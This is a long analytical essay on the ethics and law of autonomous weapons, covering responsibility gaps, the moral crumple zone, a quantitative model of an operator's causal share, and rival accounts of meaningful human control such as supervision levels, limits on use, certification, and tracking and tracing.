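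Real accidents rarely fit the third case neatly. The Patriot shot down the American F-18 after Hawley's warning about the automatic mode and the loss of the British Tornado, which makes the malfunction harder to call unforeseeable. Whether an army could have foreseen a malfunction depends on what it has bothered to find out. An army that does not investigate one malfunction has much less excuse when another happens.

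### Answering for a risk taken in advance

The most direct reply to Matthias and Sparrow is that the commander chose to take the risk. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues that the commander meets both of Matthias's conditions. He has control because he can decide whether to activate the weapon, and he has enough knowledge because anyone who activates an autonomous weapon can foresee that it may make errors.

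This is right in that a person can be responsible without foreseeing the exact harm. A driver who speeds past a school is to blame for hitting a child, even though she could not have known which child would step into the road. But a careful driver can also foresee accidents, and we don't blame her for every one. Blame depends on whether the risk was worth taking and whether the person did enough to reduce it. The commander in the desert must therefore explain why he sent the munition, but if his reasons were good, he deserves no blame for the clinic.

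Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person could accept responsibility in advance. Someone who takes a prestigious office would agree to answer for what the weapon does, even with no other causal link to its actions. The relatives of those killed would then at least know who is responsible. This proposal comes close to meeting Sparrow's demand that someone should "accept responsibility, or be capable of being held responsible".

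However, the agreement cannot make the office-holder guilty of something they neither did nor could have prevented. The agreement also has to be voluntary. A general or a minister can refuse a promotion, but a lieutenant ordered to sign for a weapon has much less choice.

Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that responsibility belongs to the whole chain of command instead of a single person. The official who approved the weapon, the general who sent it to the war and the officer who drew the search area would each answer for their own decision. This fits the way armies work, and it makes Sparrow's question, which considers the programmer and the commander one at a time, much less puzzling. In practice, each person in the chain may blame someone else. An army could make this harder by recording who approved what, and on what evidence.

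### A failure rate that everyone has accepted

Simpson and Müller agree that nobody would be to blame for some harms, but they argue that this need not make a weapon impermissible. Their first example is a bridge that engineers build to carry vehicles of up to 5 tons and to withstand the conditions that a regulator considers reasonable. If it collapses under a 7-ton truck, the driver is responsible. If it collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is responsible, and probably the inspector too. But if a once-in-300-years flood destroys a well-built bridge, nobody is to blame, because nobody had a duty to build it stronger.

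They call the required degree of reliability the "tolerance level" and apply the same idea to weapons. Public authorities would set the level, engineers would build weapons that meet it, and commanders would use them only in conditions the authorities had approved. Anyone who failed to do their part would be to blame for the resulting deaths. If everyone did their part, the weapon might still attack, say, one civilian for every 100 combatants, and nobody would be to blame for the attacks on civilians.

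Simpson and Müller require that an autonomous weapon expose civilians on the other side to less risk than a human army would, and that the risk be as low as technology allows. They compare such a weapon to a dam above a valley that often floods. The dam might burst and drown the villagers, but if it makes drowning less likely overall, the villagers have reason to want it. Soldiers on the side that owns the weapons gain even more, since they no longer have to fight, but Simpson and Müller see no injustice in this as long as the civilians are safer too.

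They also separate blame from liability. A company that is right to sell a useful drug may still owe compensation to the few patients the drug harms. A state could likewise owe compensation to the victims of a malfunction, even if it was permissible to use the weapon.

This is the best answer to Sparrow, but it depends heavily on the first condition, which the published evidence cannot yet confirm. It also leaves a problem for individual victims. Suppose the tolerance level permits 10 attacks on civilians for every 1,000 on combatants, and the weapon carries out 25. Someone is probably to blame for the excess, but unless an investigation finds a separate cause for each attack, nobody can tell a family whether their relative died in one of the 10 permitted attacks or one of the other 15. If the army does not count its victims, nobody will know that the weapon exceeded the limit.

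The state that uses the weapon would presumably also set the tolerated level of risk, and the civilians at risk cannot vote in that state. Simpson and Müller answer that authorities who regulate badly are to blame. That identifies who is responsible in principle, but those authorities will probably never have to face the victims' families.

Even without autonomous weapons, some deaths in war are nobody's fault. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, compares an expert archer, who allows for the wind and waits for a lull, with a novice who shoots rashly. The expert can still miss if the wind changes after the release. Devitt writes that for most of the history of long-range weapons, people have regarded such deaths as terrible but not immoral, provided that those who fired did the best their ability and knowledge allowed.

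Sparrow can reply that wrongful attacks for which nobody is to blame are now the exception, and that autonomous weapons would make them the rule. But that would not obviously be worse. Suppose soldiers carry out 100 wrongful attacks in a war, and nobody is to blame for 10 of them. Machines in the same war would carry out 20, and nobody would be to blame for 18. The machines would leave more families with nobody to blame, but they would carry out 80 fewer wrongful attacks. Someone who still prefers the soldiers has to explain why having someone to blame matters so much to people who would otherwise not have been attacked.

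### The moral crumple zone

A mistake by an autonomous weapon may leave nobody to blame, which is a responsibility gap, or it may lead people to blame the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls the second outcome a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a highly automated system, the nearest human operator may similarly absorb the blame, which protects the system and those who built it, even though the operator had little control over what happened.

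The two problems are connected. People who have suffered a terrible loss want someone punished, even when nobody deserves it. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) notes that the philosopher John Danaher calls these cases "retribution gaps". Under pressure to punish someone, an army can easily blame the operator, whose name is on the log.

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, explain how system design produces scapegoats. Designers often keep a person in the loop to deal with unexpected events, even when that person may be unable to. The person then has what Douer and Meyer call role responsibility, a duty to prevent bad outcomes, but little causal responsibility, or actual influence on those outcomes.

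The officer whose order set off the Patriot shot at the F-18 is a partial example. The officer may have deserved some blame for not checking the available information, but punishing only that officer would have ignored the responsibility of the people who could have fixed the automatic mode years earlier.

If the officers' account of Lavender is accurate, the people who approved its targets were in a similar position. They share responsibility for the strikes because they could have refused or objected. But the commanders who accepted the system's error rate and pressed for more targets had more control over how many innocent people would die.

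### Measuring the operator's share

Douer and Meyer try to put a number on how much an operator contributes. Their model uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. If an event happens with probability *p*, the uncertainty about whether it will happen is

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

The unit is the bit. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and an event that is certain to happen has zero.

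Let *Z* stand for whether the combined system of person and machine attacks an object, and *Y* for whether the machine classified that object as a target. The operator's share of causal responsibility is then

Resp(*Z*) = *H*(*Z* | *Y*) / *H*(*Z*)

The denominator is the uncertainty about whether an attack will happen. The numerator is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once we know the machine's classification. If the operator always follows the machine, no uncertainty remains and the share is 0. If knowing the classification doesn't help us predict what the operator will do, the share is 1.

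In Douer and Meyer's weapon example, 20% of the objects are targets. The machine and the operator observe different things, such as a radar signal and a camera image. Each has a sensitivity, meaning the ability to tell targets from other objects, which is measured as the distance in standard deviations between the average readings for the two kinds of object. The operator knows how good the machine is, combines its classification with her own observation, and makes the final decision on every object.

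Suppose the machine has a sensitivity of 2 and the operator a sensitivity of 1. According to the model's formulas, the machine will classify about 193 of 1,000 objects as targets. The operator attacks about 178 of these and about 7 of the other 807. Without knowing the machine's classification, we would give each object an 18.5% chance of attack, which is an uncertainty of 0.691 bits. For an object that the machine has marked as a target, the chance is 92% and the uncertainty 0.401 bits. For the rest, the chance is under 1% and the uncertainty 0.071 bits. So

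*H*(*Z* | *Y*) = 0.193 × 0.401 + 0.807 × 0.071 ≈ 0.135

Resp(*Z*) = 0.135 / 0.691 ≈ 0.20

The operator makes the final decision on all 1,000 objects, but her causal share is about 20%. Swapping the two sensitivities raises her share to 89%.

| Per 1,000 objects | Machine twice as sensitive as operator | Operator twice as sensitive as machine |
|---|---|---|
| Objects the machine marks as targets | 193 | 119 |
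| Marked objects the operator attacks | 178 | 69 |
| Unmarked objects the operator attacks | 7 | 125 |
| Operator's causal share | 20% | 89% |

The operator's share of responsibility falls as the machine improves because a sensible operator gives more weight to better advice, which makes her choices easier to predict from the machine's classification. When the machine is more than three times as sensitive as she is, her share is close to zero. This happens even if she keeps all her authority and is neither lazy nor biased. The model does not include time, so it gives the same result whether she must approve each attack or only has a veto.

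The example depends on some odd values. It treats attacking the wrong object as only two-thirds as bad as missing a target, so the operator attacks about 44 of the 54 wrong objects that the machine marks. An army that cared more about civilians would want her to be more cautious. Douer and Meyer report that different values did not change their general conclusions, as long as the operator and the machine's designers share them. If they value the outcomes very differently, the operator relies less on the machine and her share of the responsibility rises, even when the machine is much better at telling targets apart.

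*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) reports a later set of experiments. In the first, people's behaviour mostly matched the model, except when less accurate participants used an accurate system. Participants also judged their own contribution fairly well, so an operator who feels that she adds little when working with a very good machine may be right.

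### What the number leaves out

The measure is useful before anyone uses a weapon, because it can identify jobs in which a person will have a duty to prevent errors but almost no influence over them. It could also help an operator who faces unfair blame. But it measures how much her choices affect the outcome, whether or not they improve it. An operator who decided whether to attack each object by tossing a coin would score 100%, because the machine's classification would not help predict what she attacks.

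At the other extreme, the model gives a score of 0 to an operator who approves everything without looking at the screen. It gives the same score to an operator who checks every object thoroughly and finds that the machine is right each time, even though only the second has done her duty.

The share is also an average over many decisions, so it does not show who caused a particular death. Douer and Meyer describe another measure for single events, which gives a person a score of 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of other changes needed before that person's choice would have made a difference. Suppose an attack needed only one approval and two officers approved it. Either officer's refusal would have stopped the attack only if the other had also refused, so *N* is 1 and each officer scores one half.

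Moral responsibility depends on what a person knew or should have known, what they were free to do, and why they acted as they did, not on their causal share. If both officers knew that the building was a school, each is fully to blame. An operator with a causal share of 20% who sees children on the screen and approves the attack anyway is as guilty as if she had found the target herself. If an operator with a share of 89% makes a reasonable mistake, he may deserve no blame.

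The formula also includes only the operator and the machine. It leaves out the general who sent the weapon to a crowded city and the official who approved it after poor tests. For a weapon that attacks with no operator involved, the formula gives a human share of zero, even if the commander who launched it knew that it could not tell a school bus from a troop carrier. Some accounts of human control therefore require that a weapon's conduct lead back to a person who understands it, a condition known as tracing.

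## At what point must a human exercise control?

Investigators can trace a wrongful attack back to a person only if that person made a decision about it. That decision might come seconds before impact, at launch, or years earlier when engineers test the weapon. The ICRC (2021) notes that the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose the specific target, so people who want human control have to say which decision the human must make instead.

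The phrase "human in the loop" doesn't specify when a human must exercise control. *Principles into Practice*, a text on military AI, points out that the "loop" can be anything from a strategic decision to a real-time task. The main proposals differ in how far before the strike the last human decision can come.

### A person who thinks about each target

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, wants that decision as close to the strike as possible. Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, distinguishes five levels of supervision:

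1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. Software lists targets and a person chooses which to attack.
3. Software selects a target and a person must approve it.
4. Software selects a target and a person has limited time to veto it.
5. Software selects a target and attacks it with no human involvement.

Sharkey requires the person to know the target area, have time to deliberate, and be able to call off the attack quickly. Level 1 is his ideal. He might accept Level 2 if the person actually weighs each target, though he worries that people will simply choose the top target on a ranked list. He rejects the other three levels, so his rule would forbid both autonomous weapons and the common compromise in which a machine proposes each strike and an officer approves it.

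Sharkey's reasons come from psychology. People's fast, automatic reasoning starts before their slower, deliberate reasoning, and it makes a story from scraps of information without checking for what is missing. An operator who sees a man firing a rifle may take him for a fighter and miss the wolf hunting the man's goats. At Level 3, the machine's recommendation already suggests a story. Sharkey cites an experiment by the engineer Mary Cummings on supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight, in which operators at this level became significantly less accurate when the computer's recommendation was wrong. At Level 4, the attack goes ahead unless somebody objects, which Sharkey thinks undermines the legal presumptions that protect civilians.

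The levels are less distinct in practice than on paper. An officer choosing from a long list at Level 2 is hardly deliberating if he spends 20 seconds on each name. But an officer at Level 3 might deliberate quite well if he has to write down his own assessment before seeing the machine's.

Missile defence is the obvious problem for Sharkey's rule. A crew with seconds to stop an incoming missile has no time to deliberate, so forbidding Level 4 would leave the ship undefended. Sharkey uses the Patriot shootdowns in Iraq to show the danger of hurried vetoes, but the F-18 case is a poor example, because the missile was launched on an officer's order and not because someone failed to veto a target in time.

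One answer is to keep the levels but let the situation determine which one applies. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) propose "if-then" rules. The "if" part describes the weapon's mission, where it will operate and how it will perform its tasks, and the "then" part gives the level of control the law would require. Such a rule might allow control by veto for a ship's gun that fires only at incoming missiles, and require Level 1 for any strike in a town. Their *Toward a normative model of meaningful human control over weapons systems* would make the higher levels the default and have states agree on exceptions. States would surely argue about the exceptions, but a state that wanted less control would have to justify it.

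### One decision for each attack

Article 36's demand for meaningful human control "over individual attacks" is looser than Sharkey's, because a single attack can hit several targets. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016), Heather Roff and Richard Moyes argue that, to meet this demand, a person must apply legal judgement to every attack, and the weapon must not move on to another attack until a person orders it to. That person must be at the tactical level, where commanders direct particular engagements, so a general's approval of the whole campaign is not enough.

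Roff and Moyes also call for control before and after the attack. Beforehand, designers must make the weapon predictable and reliable, and the armed forces must train people to use it. Afterwards, an identifiable person must face consequences if the attack was wrongful. These controls support the commander's decision but do not replace it.

Under this rule, a commander could send a munition against a group of tanks in a valley and let it choose which to hit first. The munition would not be allowed to fly on to the next valley and look for more tanks.

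Nobody has settled how long one attack can last or how wide an area it can cover. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, in offence or defence, but gives no limit on their duration or area. Roff and Moyes accept that one attack can include several uses of force against several objects, and that it is an open question how close together these must be.

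Lawyers also disagree about when an attack begins. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study by SIPRI and the ICRC (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), describes one view that an attack begins when the weapon detects or selects a target. On that view, a Harpy starts a new attack each time it detects a radar, and a rule of one human order per attack would require a person to approve every dive.

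Boulanin and colleagues think an attack begins when someone activates the weapon. From then on, anything in the area that matches the target profile is in direct danger, even if the weapon has not detected it yet, much as a mine endangers people before anyone steps on it. On this view, a Harpy's nine-hour search could be a single attack, and one decision at launch could cover all of it.

The second view describes the danger better, but it gives armies a reason to define "attack" more broadly. An army could send weapons against every radar in a province for a week, call it one attack, and claim that a human had controlled it. Roff and Moyes foresaw this, and argue that as an attack widens, the commander knows less about where force will be used and eventually can hardly predict the outcome. They want the requirement of human control to stop the legal meaning of "attack" from expanding.

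This is slightly circular, since we are supposed to use the meaning of "attack" to decide where control is needed, but we then use the need for control to decide what counts as an attack. Still, it suggests a workable test. Boulanin and colleagues write that an attack's lawfulness depends on whether the user's assumptions about the target and its surroundings remain valid. An attack is too long if the facts on which the commander approved it are likely to change before it ends. Those facts may change within minutes on a busy street, or within hours on the open sea.

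Attackers also have to monitor a long attack for longer. The law requires them to do everything feasible to cancel an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military. A crew that has no contact with its munition can truthfully say that nothing was feasible, but the army could have bought a munition with a radio link or planned a shorter search.

### More than a button

Some people take meaningful human control to mean that somebody must press a button or pull a trigger for every shot. Roff complains about this reading in *Magnifying human confusion*, which she wrote for CERL, a centre on ethics and the rule of law, after a 2024 conference in Vienna. She says that she and Moyes used "human control" to mean the processes and rules with which people govern the use of weapons. They did not mean physical control, which nobody has over any weapon after releasing it, whether a stone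 from a sling or a nuclear missile. Roff thinks it perverse to prefer an unguided mortar that would do more harm merely because a human fired it.

Her complaint is fair, since the 2016 paper itself denied that pressing a button without understanding the situation counts as control.

But the same paper gives some support to people who want a human decision close to the strike. It says that a weapon may not begin a new attack without a human order, which is much more specific than "processes and rules". In the later article, Roff imagines a combat aircraft that flies to a set location, assesses the threats there, chooses a munition, fires it and flies home. She says that this aircraft could be permissible under meaningful human control. If it fires at several threats, the two positions are consistent only if the whole flight counts as one attack or a person orders each further attack.

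Roff also recalls that Moyes privately called the phrase a "political concept" for bringing states to the negotiating table. That may explain why Article 36 left so much of the detail open.

### Limits on place, time and target

If nobody will be watching the weapon, the person who launches it can at least restrict what it can do. Boulanin and colleagues recommend combining three kinds of control. Users can limit the weapon's task, its types of target, where and how long it searches, and the effects of its strikes, and make sure it can be switched off. They can control the surroundings, for instance by keeping civilians out of the area. They can also supervise the weapon and intervene when necessary.

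These limits are meant to keep the launch decision sound until the weapon strikes. A house stops being a lawful target when the soldiers using it leave, and a shorter search gives them less time to leave before the strike. Limits on target type also help because weapons respond to technical signals, while applying the law requires value judgements. Restricting a weapon to radars on warships leaves fewer such judgements to get wrong than letting it attack any vehicle near the front.

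Loosening the limits on where and how long a munition searches can disproportionately increase the number of civilians it encounters. In an invented example, one civilian convoy enters each 100 square kilometres of a region every ten hours on average. A munition that searches within 2 kilometres of a point for half an hour covers about 13 square kilometres, and a convoy will enter that area about once in 160 missions. If it searches within 20 kilometres for nine hours, it covers about 1,257 square kilometres, and around 11 convoys will enter per mission. The radius is ten times larger and the search 18 times longer, but the number of convoys is 1,800 times higher because the area grows with the square of the radius.

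A limit on the number of engagements restricts how often a weapon can repeat a mistake before a person looks at the results, though it doesn't make the first mistake less likely. If the software mistakes a common civilian truck for a rocket launcher and there are 12 such trucks in the area, a limit of two engagements saves at least ten. The limit has to apply to the whole launch, not just to each munition, because 50 munitions with one warhead each could still destroy all 12. Someone also has to find out what the first strikes hit before allowing any more.

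This approach would allow a Harpy to search a small patch of empty desert for half an hour, but not to circle a town with a civilian airport all day. The ICRC would go further and ban autonomous weapons that target people.

Armies may object that tight limits defeat the purpose of a weapon that looks for hidden or moving targets, since an enemy radar can be driven out of the search area. But the limits can vary with the surroundings, so a navy could use a much larger search area at sea than an army could in a city. In populated areas, the limits do make the weapon less useful militarily, and people who support them have to accept that.

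One political advantage of the limits is that experts who disagreed about the future of human control could accept them. At the workshop behind the study, some thought better technology would one day reduce the need for human control during attacks, while others thought the law would always require human judgement. Boulanin and colleagues report that both groups accepted the three kinds of control as a minimum.

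### Control through the whole targeting process

When an air force bombs a fixed target such as a bridge, the pilot usually has little to decide. Technology and Society describes how teams of analysts and weapons specialists choose the target days or weeks in advance, and a senior official approves it after consulting lawyers. The pilot's main job is to bring the bomb to the point of release. The pilot can call off the attack if there are civilians in the area, but has to look for them while flying and watching for missiles.

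Pilots exercise very little of the human control over an airstrike. Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar who has studied military targeting, argues that people exercise control throughout the targeting process, and that the debate pays too much attention to whoever acts last. On this account, a weapon could attack without supervision if people had set the targeting rules and made the other important decisions before launching it.

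Australia has described a five-stage system of this kind, which Kate Devitt summarises in *Meaningful Human Command*, a 2023 chapter. Law and government policy first constrain the design. The armed forces then test and certify the weapon and train its users. Before deployment, the government and commanders give strategic guidance and set the weapon's operating parameters. The government must then approve the deployment, and commanders finally decide on the weapon's use under targeting directives and rules of engagement. The armed forces must keep a record of these decisions that others can audit.

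Planning an attack with an autonomous weapon differs from planning to bomb a particular bridge because people can go through all the same stages and choose only a class of target. Hundreds of people may be involved without any of them deciding to attack the object that the weapon eventually hits.

A supporter can reply that the final stage could impose limits so narrow that only a few known objects qualify as targets. That is a good answer where intelligence is reliable, but much of the control then comes from the limits. Involving more people also creates more chances for information to be lost, as happened in Uruzgan with the analysts' warning about children.

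### Orders written in advance

Some machines act too fast for a person to follow, and others do so little for so long that a person stops paying attention. Devitt argues that in both cases, people can make better decisions beforehand than during the operation. She proposes that commanders write an "advance control directive" for an autonomous system, modeled on the advance care directive, in which patients state which treatments they would refuse if they could no longer decide for themselves.

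A commander would first work through possible situations in simulation with lawyers, technical experts and experienced officers. The simulation would slow down a fast attack so that people could examine each decision, and speed up a slow patrol so that they stayed alert. The resulting directive would describe what the system can do, the terrain and weather it suits, and the missions it may carry out. It would also record the commander's goals and accepted risks, and who is responsible for what. Senior officers would have to understand the directives for the systems under their command and accept ultimate responsibility for deploying them.

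A system out of contact could then do only what its directive authorised. Devitt's less controversial examples include a torpedo sent to disable a ship and robots that search tunnels for trapped miners. She claims that if using a weapon that selects its own targets is ever justified, a directive should set out the justification. She does not claim that weapons should select their own targets.

Devitt raises the main objection herself. There is plenty of evidence that advance care directives fail to affect the outcomes that matter. They fail because a patient's condition changes quickly and in ways that nobody discussed beforehand, and war is unlikely to be more predictable than illness.

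She replies that an army can restrict a machine to functions that people can plan for, and that the machine will not depart from the agreed actions. The restriction helps, but obedience may not, because in a situation nobody foresaw, an obedient machine will carry out an instruction written for a different one. The cases also differ morally, since a patient accepts risks to his own body, whereas a commander would be accepting risks on behalf of civilians who never agreed to them.

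Adam Hepworth and colleagues use the same name for a rather different idea in the 2026 chapter *Meaningful Human Command*. Devitt expects orders for machines to be more detailed than orders for people, whereas Hepworth and colleagues want a commander to state a mission's purpose and limits and leave the machine to work out how to achieve it. Many Western armies say they already treat junior officers this way, which they call mission command. Hepworth and colleagues object to meaningful human control because constant supervision depends on radio links that an enemy can jam, and because waiting for a person gives up the machine's speed.

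The chapter illustrates the idea with a fictional unarmed vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses one of three routes and tells the vehicle to report back with a recommendation if changing route would add more than 5% to the journey time. When the vehicle raises too much dust, it slows down, which adds 2 to 3% and needs no permission. Later a fallen tree blocks the track, and the only acceptable detour would add 7%. The vehicle asks for guidance, but the message does not get through, so the vehicle takes the detour. The commander approves the decision when the vehicle is already partway along the detour.

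Hepworth and colleagues present this as a success. It probably is for an ambulance, but it is much less reassuring as a model for weapons. A munition that behaved the same way might find no target in its permitted area, lose contact, and search outside the area because the mission's purpose was to destroy radars. By the time the commander could approve or reject that decision, the munition might already have killed people. A weapon could instead be set to hold fire whenever it loses contact, but then the enemy could stop it by jamming the link, which is the weakness the proposal was meant to avoid.

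Hepworth and colleagues also say that their approach aims to shape the machine's decisions through constraints and preferences, rather than to predict everything it will do. This is hard to reconcile with the view of Boulanin and colleagues that users must be able to foresee a weapon's effects well enough to limit them as the law requires. Hepworth and colleagues do require a system to have passed training, evaluation and certification for its mission, so their approach depends heavily on how well those tests work.

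### Certifying the weapon before use

Mary Cummings, whose missile experiment Sharkey cites, agrees with him that people make bad decisions under pressure, but draws almost the opposite conclusion. Sharkey wants to give people more time and a larger part in each attack. Cummings argues in Technology and Society that this is often impossible in war, and that human control is an illusion when an overloaded operator has seconds to decide. She proposes "meaningful human certification" instead.

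Under Cummings's proposal, a senior decision-maker certifies that a target is lawful and states the conditions under which it remains so. Separately, testers certify that the weapon would outperform people against such a target. Cummings would also end American arms manufacturers' legal protection from liability for battlefield accidents.

Under Cummings's proposal, a certified weapon could attack with nobody watching. In 2019 she believed that weapons could already meet the standard against fixed, well-mapped targets such as buildings and bridges. She thought computer vision was too unreliable for them to meet it against moving targets, so she would have left those to people for now. In the short run, her proposal would therefore forbid many of the weapons that worry Sharkey.

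Cummings's main example of success is the Tomahawk missile, which she considers far more accurate than a pilot. But a Tomahawk does not select its own target. It shows that testers can certify a missile's ability to reach a place, which is much easier than certifying a weapon's ability to select what to attack. Cummings accepts that people will sometimes choose the wrong target, but says it is at least clear who is accountable for such mistakes.

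Cummings herself raises the more serious objection, which is that engineers do not know how to test weapons that rely on machine learning. She can reply that a weapon nobody can test should not be certified. That works if the certifying body is willing to refuse, but refusing may be difficult when the army wants the weapon and an enemy already has one.

Even a sound certificate covers only conditions similar to those in the tests. Somebody still has to judge at launch whether the weather, terrain and civilian traffic are similar enough, and whether they will stay that way until the weapon strikes. Certification can make that judgement easier, but nobody can make the judgement years in advance.

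Armies can combine these proposals. For example, a certified weapon could also have a small search area and a supervisor. The table shows what each proposal requires by itself.

| Notion of control | When a person acts | Who acts | What the machine does alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberation on each target (Level 1) | Before each strike | An operator or commander who knows the target area | Nothing in the choice of target |
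| Choice from a list (Level 2) | Before each strike | An operator | Proposes the candidates |
| Approval (Level 3) | After the machine selects a target | An operator | Selects the target, but cannot attack without approval |
| Veto (Level 4) | In the short time before the strike | A supervisor | Selects and attacks unless someone stops it |
| Control over each attack | At the start of every attack, with further controls before and after | A tactical commander | Chooses among targets within that attack |
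| Limits on use | At launch, and later if there is supervision | The user who sets the limits | Attacks anything that matches the target profile within the limits |
| Control through the targeting process | From design to the decision to use the weapon | Officials, lawyers, analysts and commanders | Makes whatever choices the earlier stages leave open |
| Advance control directive | Before deployment | The commander who signs it, with expert advice | Acts as the written conditions authorise |
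| Command by intent | When giving the mission, and when the machine reports back | The commander | Decides how to achieve the purpose |
| Certification before use | During testing and when approving the target | Testers and a senior decision-maker | Finds, identifies and attacks the approved target |

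## What makes human control meaningful?

Two officers can approve a strike equally long before impact and have very different amounts of control. One may have read separate intelligence about the target and be able to refuse, while the other sees a name on a screen and has 20 seconds to decide. An account of meaningful control has to explain this difference, and it should also apply to weapons such as the Harpy, whose individual targets nobody approves.

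### Informed decisions, enough information, good design

*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) describes a person who sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on. Each press fires a weapon. The person fires every shot but has no idea what he is shooting at. A pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range also relies on a machine's signals, but he uses other knowledge to judge whether the attack is lawful.

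After looking at how armed forces use existing weapons, Horowitz and Scharre conclude that meaningful human control has three components:

1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
2. Operators have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their action is lawful.
3. Engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and the armed forces have trained its operators, so that people have effective control over its use.

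People disagree about how much information meaningful control requires. In 2014, Sharkey's committee asked for "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area". Horowitz and Scharre reply that commanders have lacked such awareness since at least the invention of the catapult. They ask only for enough information to judge whether the attack is lawful. A pilot can leave some of that judgement to the planners who chose the target, as long as he doesn't trust them blindly.

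The Patriot's shot at the American F-18 fails this test, because the officer whose order triggered it had not decided to shoot. The system's design and the crews' training were also poor. Describing a human as in, on or out of the loop would not reveal any of this.

However, Horowitz and Scharre insist that a practical definition must not rule out weapons that armies already use without controversy. This keeps the definition realistic but makes it hard to use to criticize accepted practice. CNAS (2015), the American think tank that published their paper, told states at the CCW that describing these components did not settle whether the concept was useful or necessary. The third component is also partly circular, because it explains meaningful control in terms of "effective control".

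### Guidance control

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) look for a fuller explanation in the philosophy of free will. John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's 1998 book *Responsibility and Control* asked what kind of control makes people responsible for their own actions. Their answer, "guidance control", has two conditions.

The process that leads to the action must respond to reasons, meaning that in a good range of circumstances it would recognise a strong reason to act differently and produce a different action. A woman with severe agoraphobia doesn't meet this condition if she sees someone in the street who needs help, knows that she ought to go out, and still can't, because her behaviour doesn't respond to a reason she accepts.

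The process must also be the person's own. A brainwashed man may reason well, but from ideas that somebody else put in his head. By contrast, someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the result, because she chose to rely on the coin and knew it was random.

Neither condition requires the person to be able to intervene at the last moment. Fischer and Ravizza consider what would have happened in other circumstances, but only as a way to learn how the process works. Their theory can therefore apply to a weapon that nobody can call back after launch.

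Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the weapon as part of the process through which people act. They turn Fischer and Ravizza's conditions into two requirements, which they call tracking and tracing, for the whole system of people and machines.

### Tracking

The word "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. To track whether something is true, a person must believe it if it is true and not believe it if it is false. Devitt illustrates this with a tank crew about to attack a building. Their data feed shows people walking past it. The enemy has faked the feed, but by coincidence there really are people outside. The crew's belief is true, and they have good reason to hold it. But they would hold it even if the street were empty, so Nozick would say they don't know it.

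Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a weapon system to track the morally relevant facts, such as whether children are present, and to change its behaviour as the relevant human reasons change. The system need not be perfectly reliable, but somebody has to set a reasonable threshold for reliability.

Suppose a commander launches a Harpy to destroy military radars and wants to spare civilians. The test of meaningful control is whether the munition would behave differently if the situation changed in ways that matter to the commander.

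| Change in the situation | What the commander would want | What the Harpy does |
|---|---|---|
| The enemy switches the radar off before the munition arrives | Look for another radar | Does not detect it and keeps searching |
| The radar belongs to a civilian airport but sends a matching signal | Hold fire | Attacks |
| A family shelters beside the antenna | Reconsider the attack | Attacks |
| The radar's crew surrenders but leaves it running | Hold fire | Attacks |

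The Harpy responds correctly to only one of the four changes, but the other three will hardly ever happen over an empty desert. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that designers can improve control by changing the surroundings as well as the machine. For example, a self-driving car that cannot cope with cyclists could use a separate lane. A half-hour search over desert might therefore satisfy the tracking condition when nine hours over a town would not. This gives a philosophical reason for the limits on place and time that many people already support on practical grounds.

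A good test record doesn't prove that a system responds to the right features. One image classifier learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies, apparently without error. It relied on snow in the background, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a weapon that has only attacked tanks may be responding to something that tends to be near tanks.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agreed with critics such as Asaro and Sharkey that the robots of 2018 could not track the reasons that matter on a disorderly battlefield. They left open whether later robots could.

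### Tracing

A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when he hits someone, but he is responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving. Philosophers say that his responsibility "traces back" to that choice. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to systems that many people design and use. They require at least one of these people to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

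The tracing condition requires at least one person to both have the knowledge and accept the responsibility. Suppose an engineer knows that the Harpy's seeker cannot distinguish an airport's radar from a military one, but thinks only the army is responsible for where it launches the weapon. The officer who launches it accepts responsibility but believes the seeker can distinguish them. Nobody satisfies the condition, so there is arguably a responsibility gap. The army could close the gap by training the officer, but adding a button for him to press would make no difference.

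Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, lists what a general should consider before using an autonomous weapon, including its accuracy and explosive power, whether it can comply with the law where it will be used, whether staff could deactivate it immediately, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its operators are trained. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders can assess all this just because an official procedure tells them to.

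The words "in a position to understand" make the condition easier to meet, because an officer who had the weapon's manual but never opened it still meets it. That is fair for deciding whether to blame him, but his ignorance is just as dangerous to the people near the radar as if he had never been given one.

### More autonomy, more control

The tracking condition implies that a more autonomous weapon can be under more meaningful human control. For example, a Harpy could be given a camera and software that calls off the dive if there are people near the antenna. It would be more autonomous than the ordinary Harpy, because it would make a choice that the ordinary Harpy cannot make. But it would also hold fire in more of the cases in which the commander would want it to. If somebody also understood the weapon and accepted responsibility for it, it would be under more meaningful human control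 than the ordinary Harpy.

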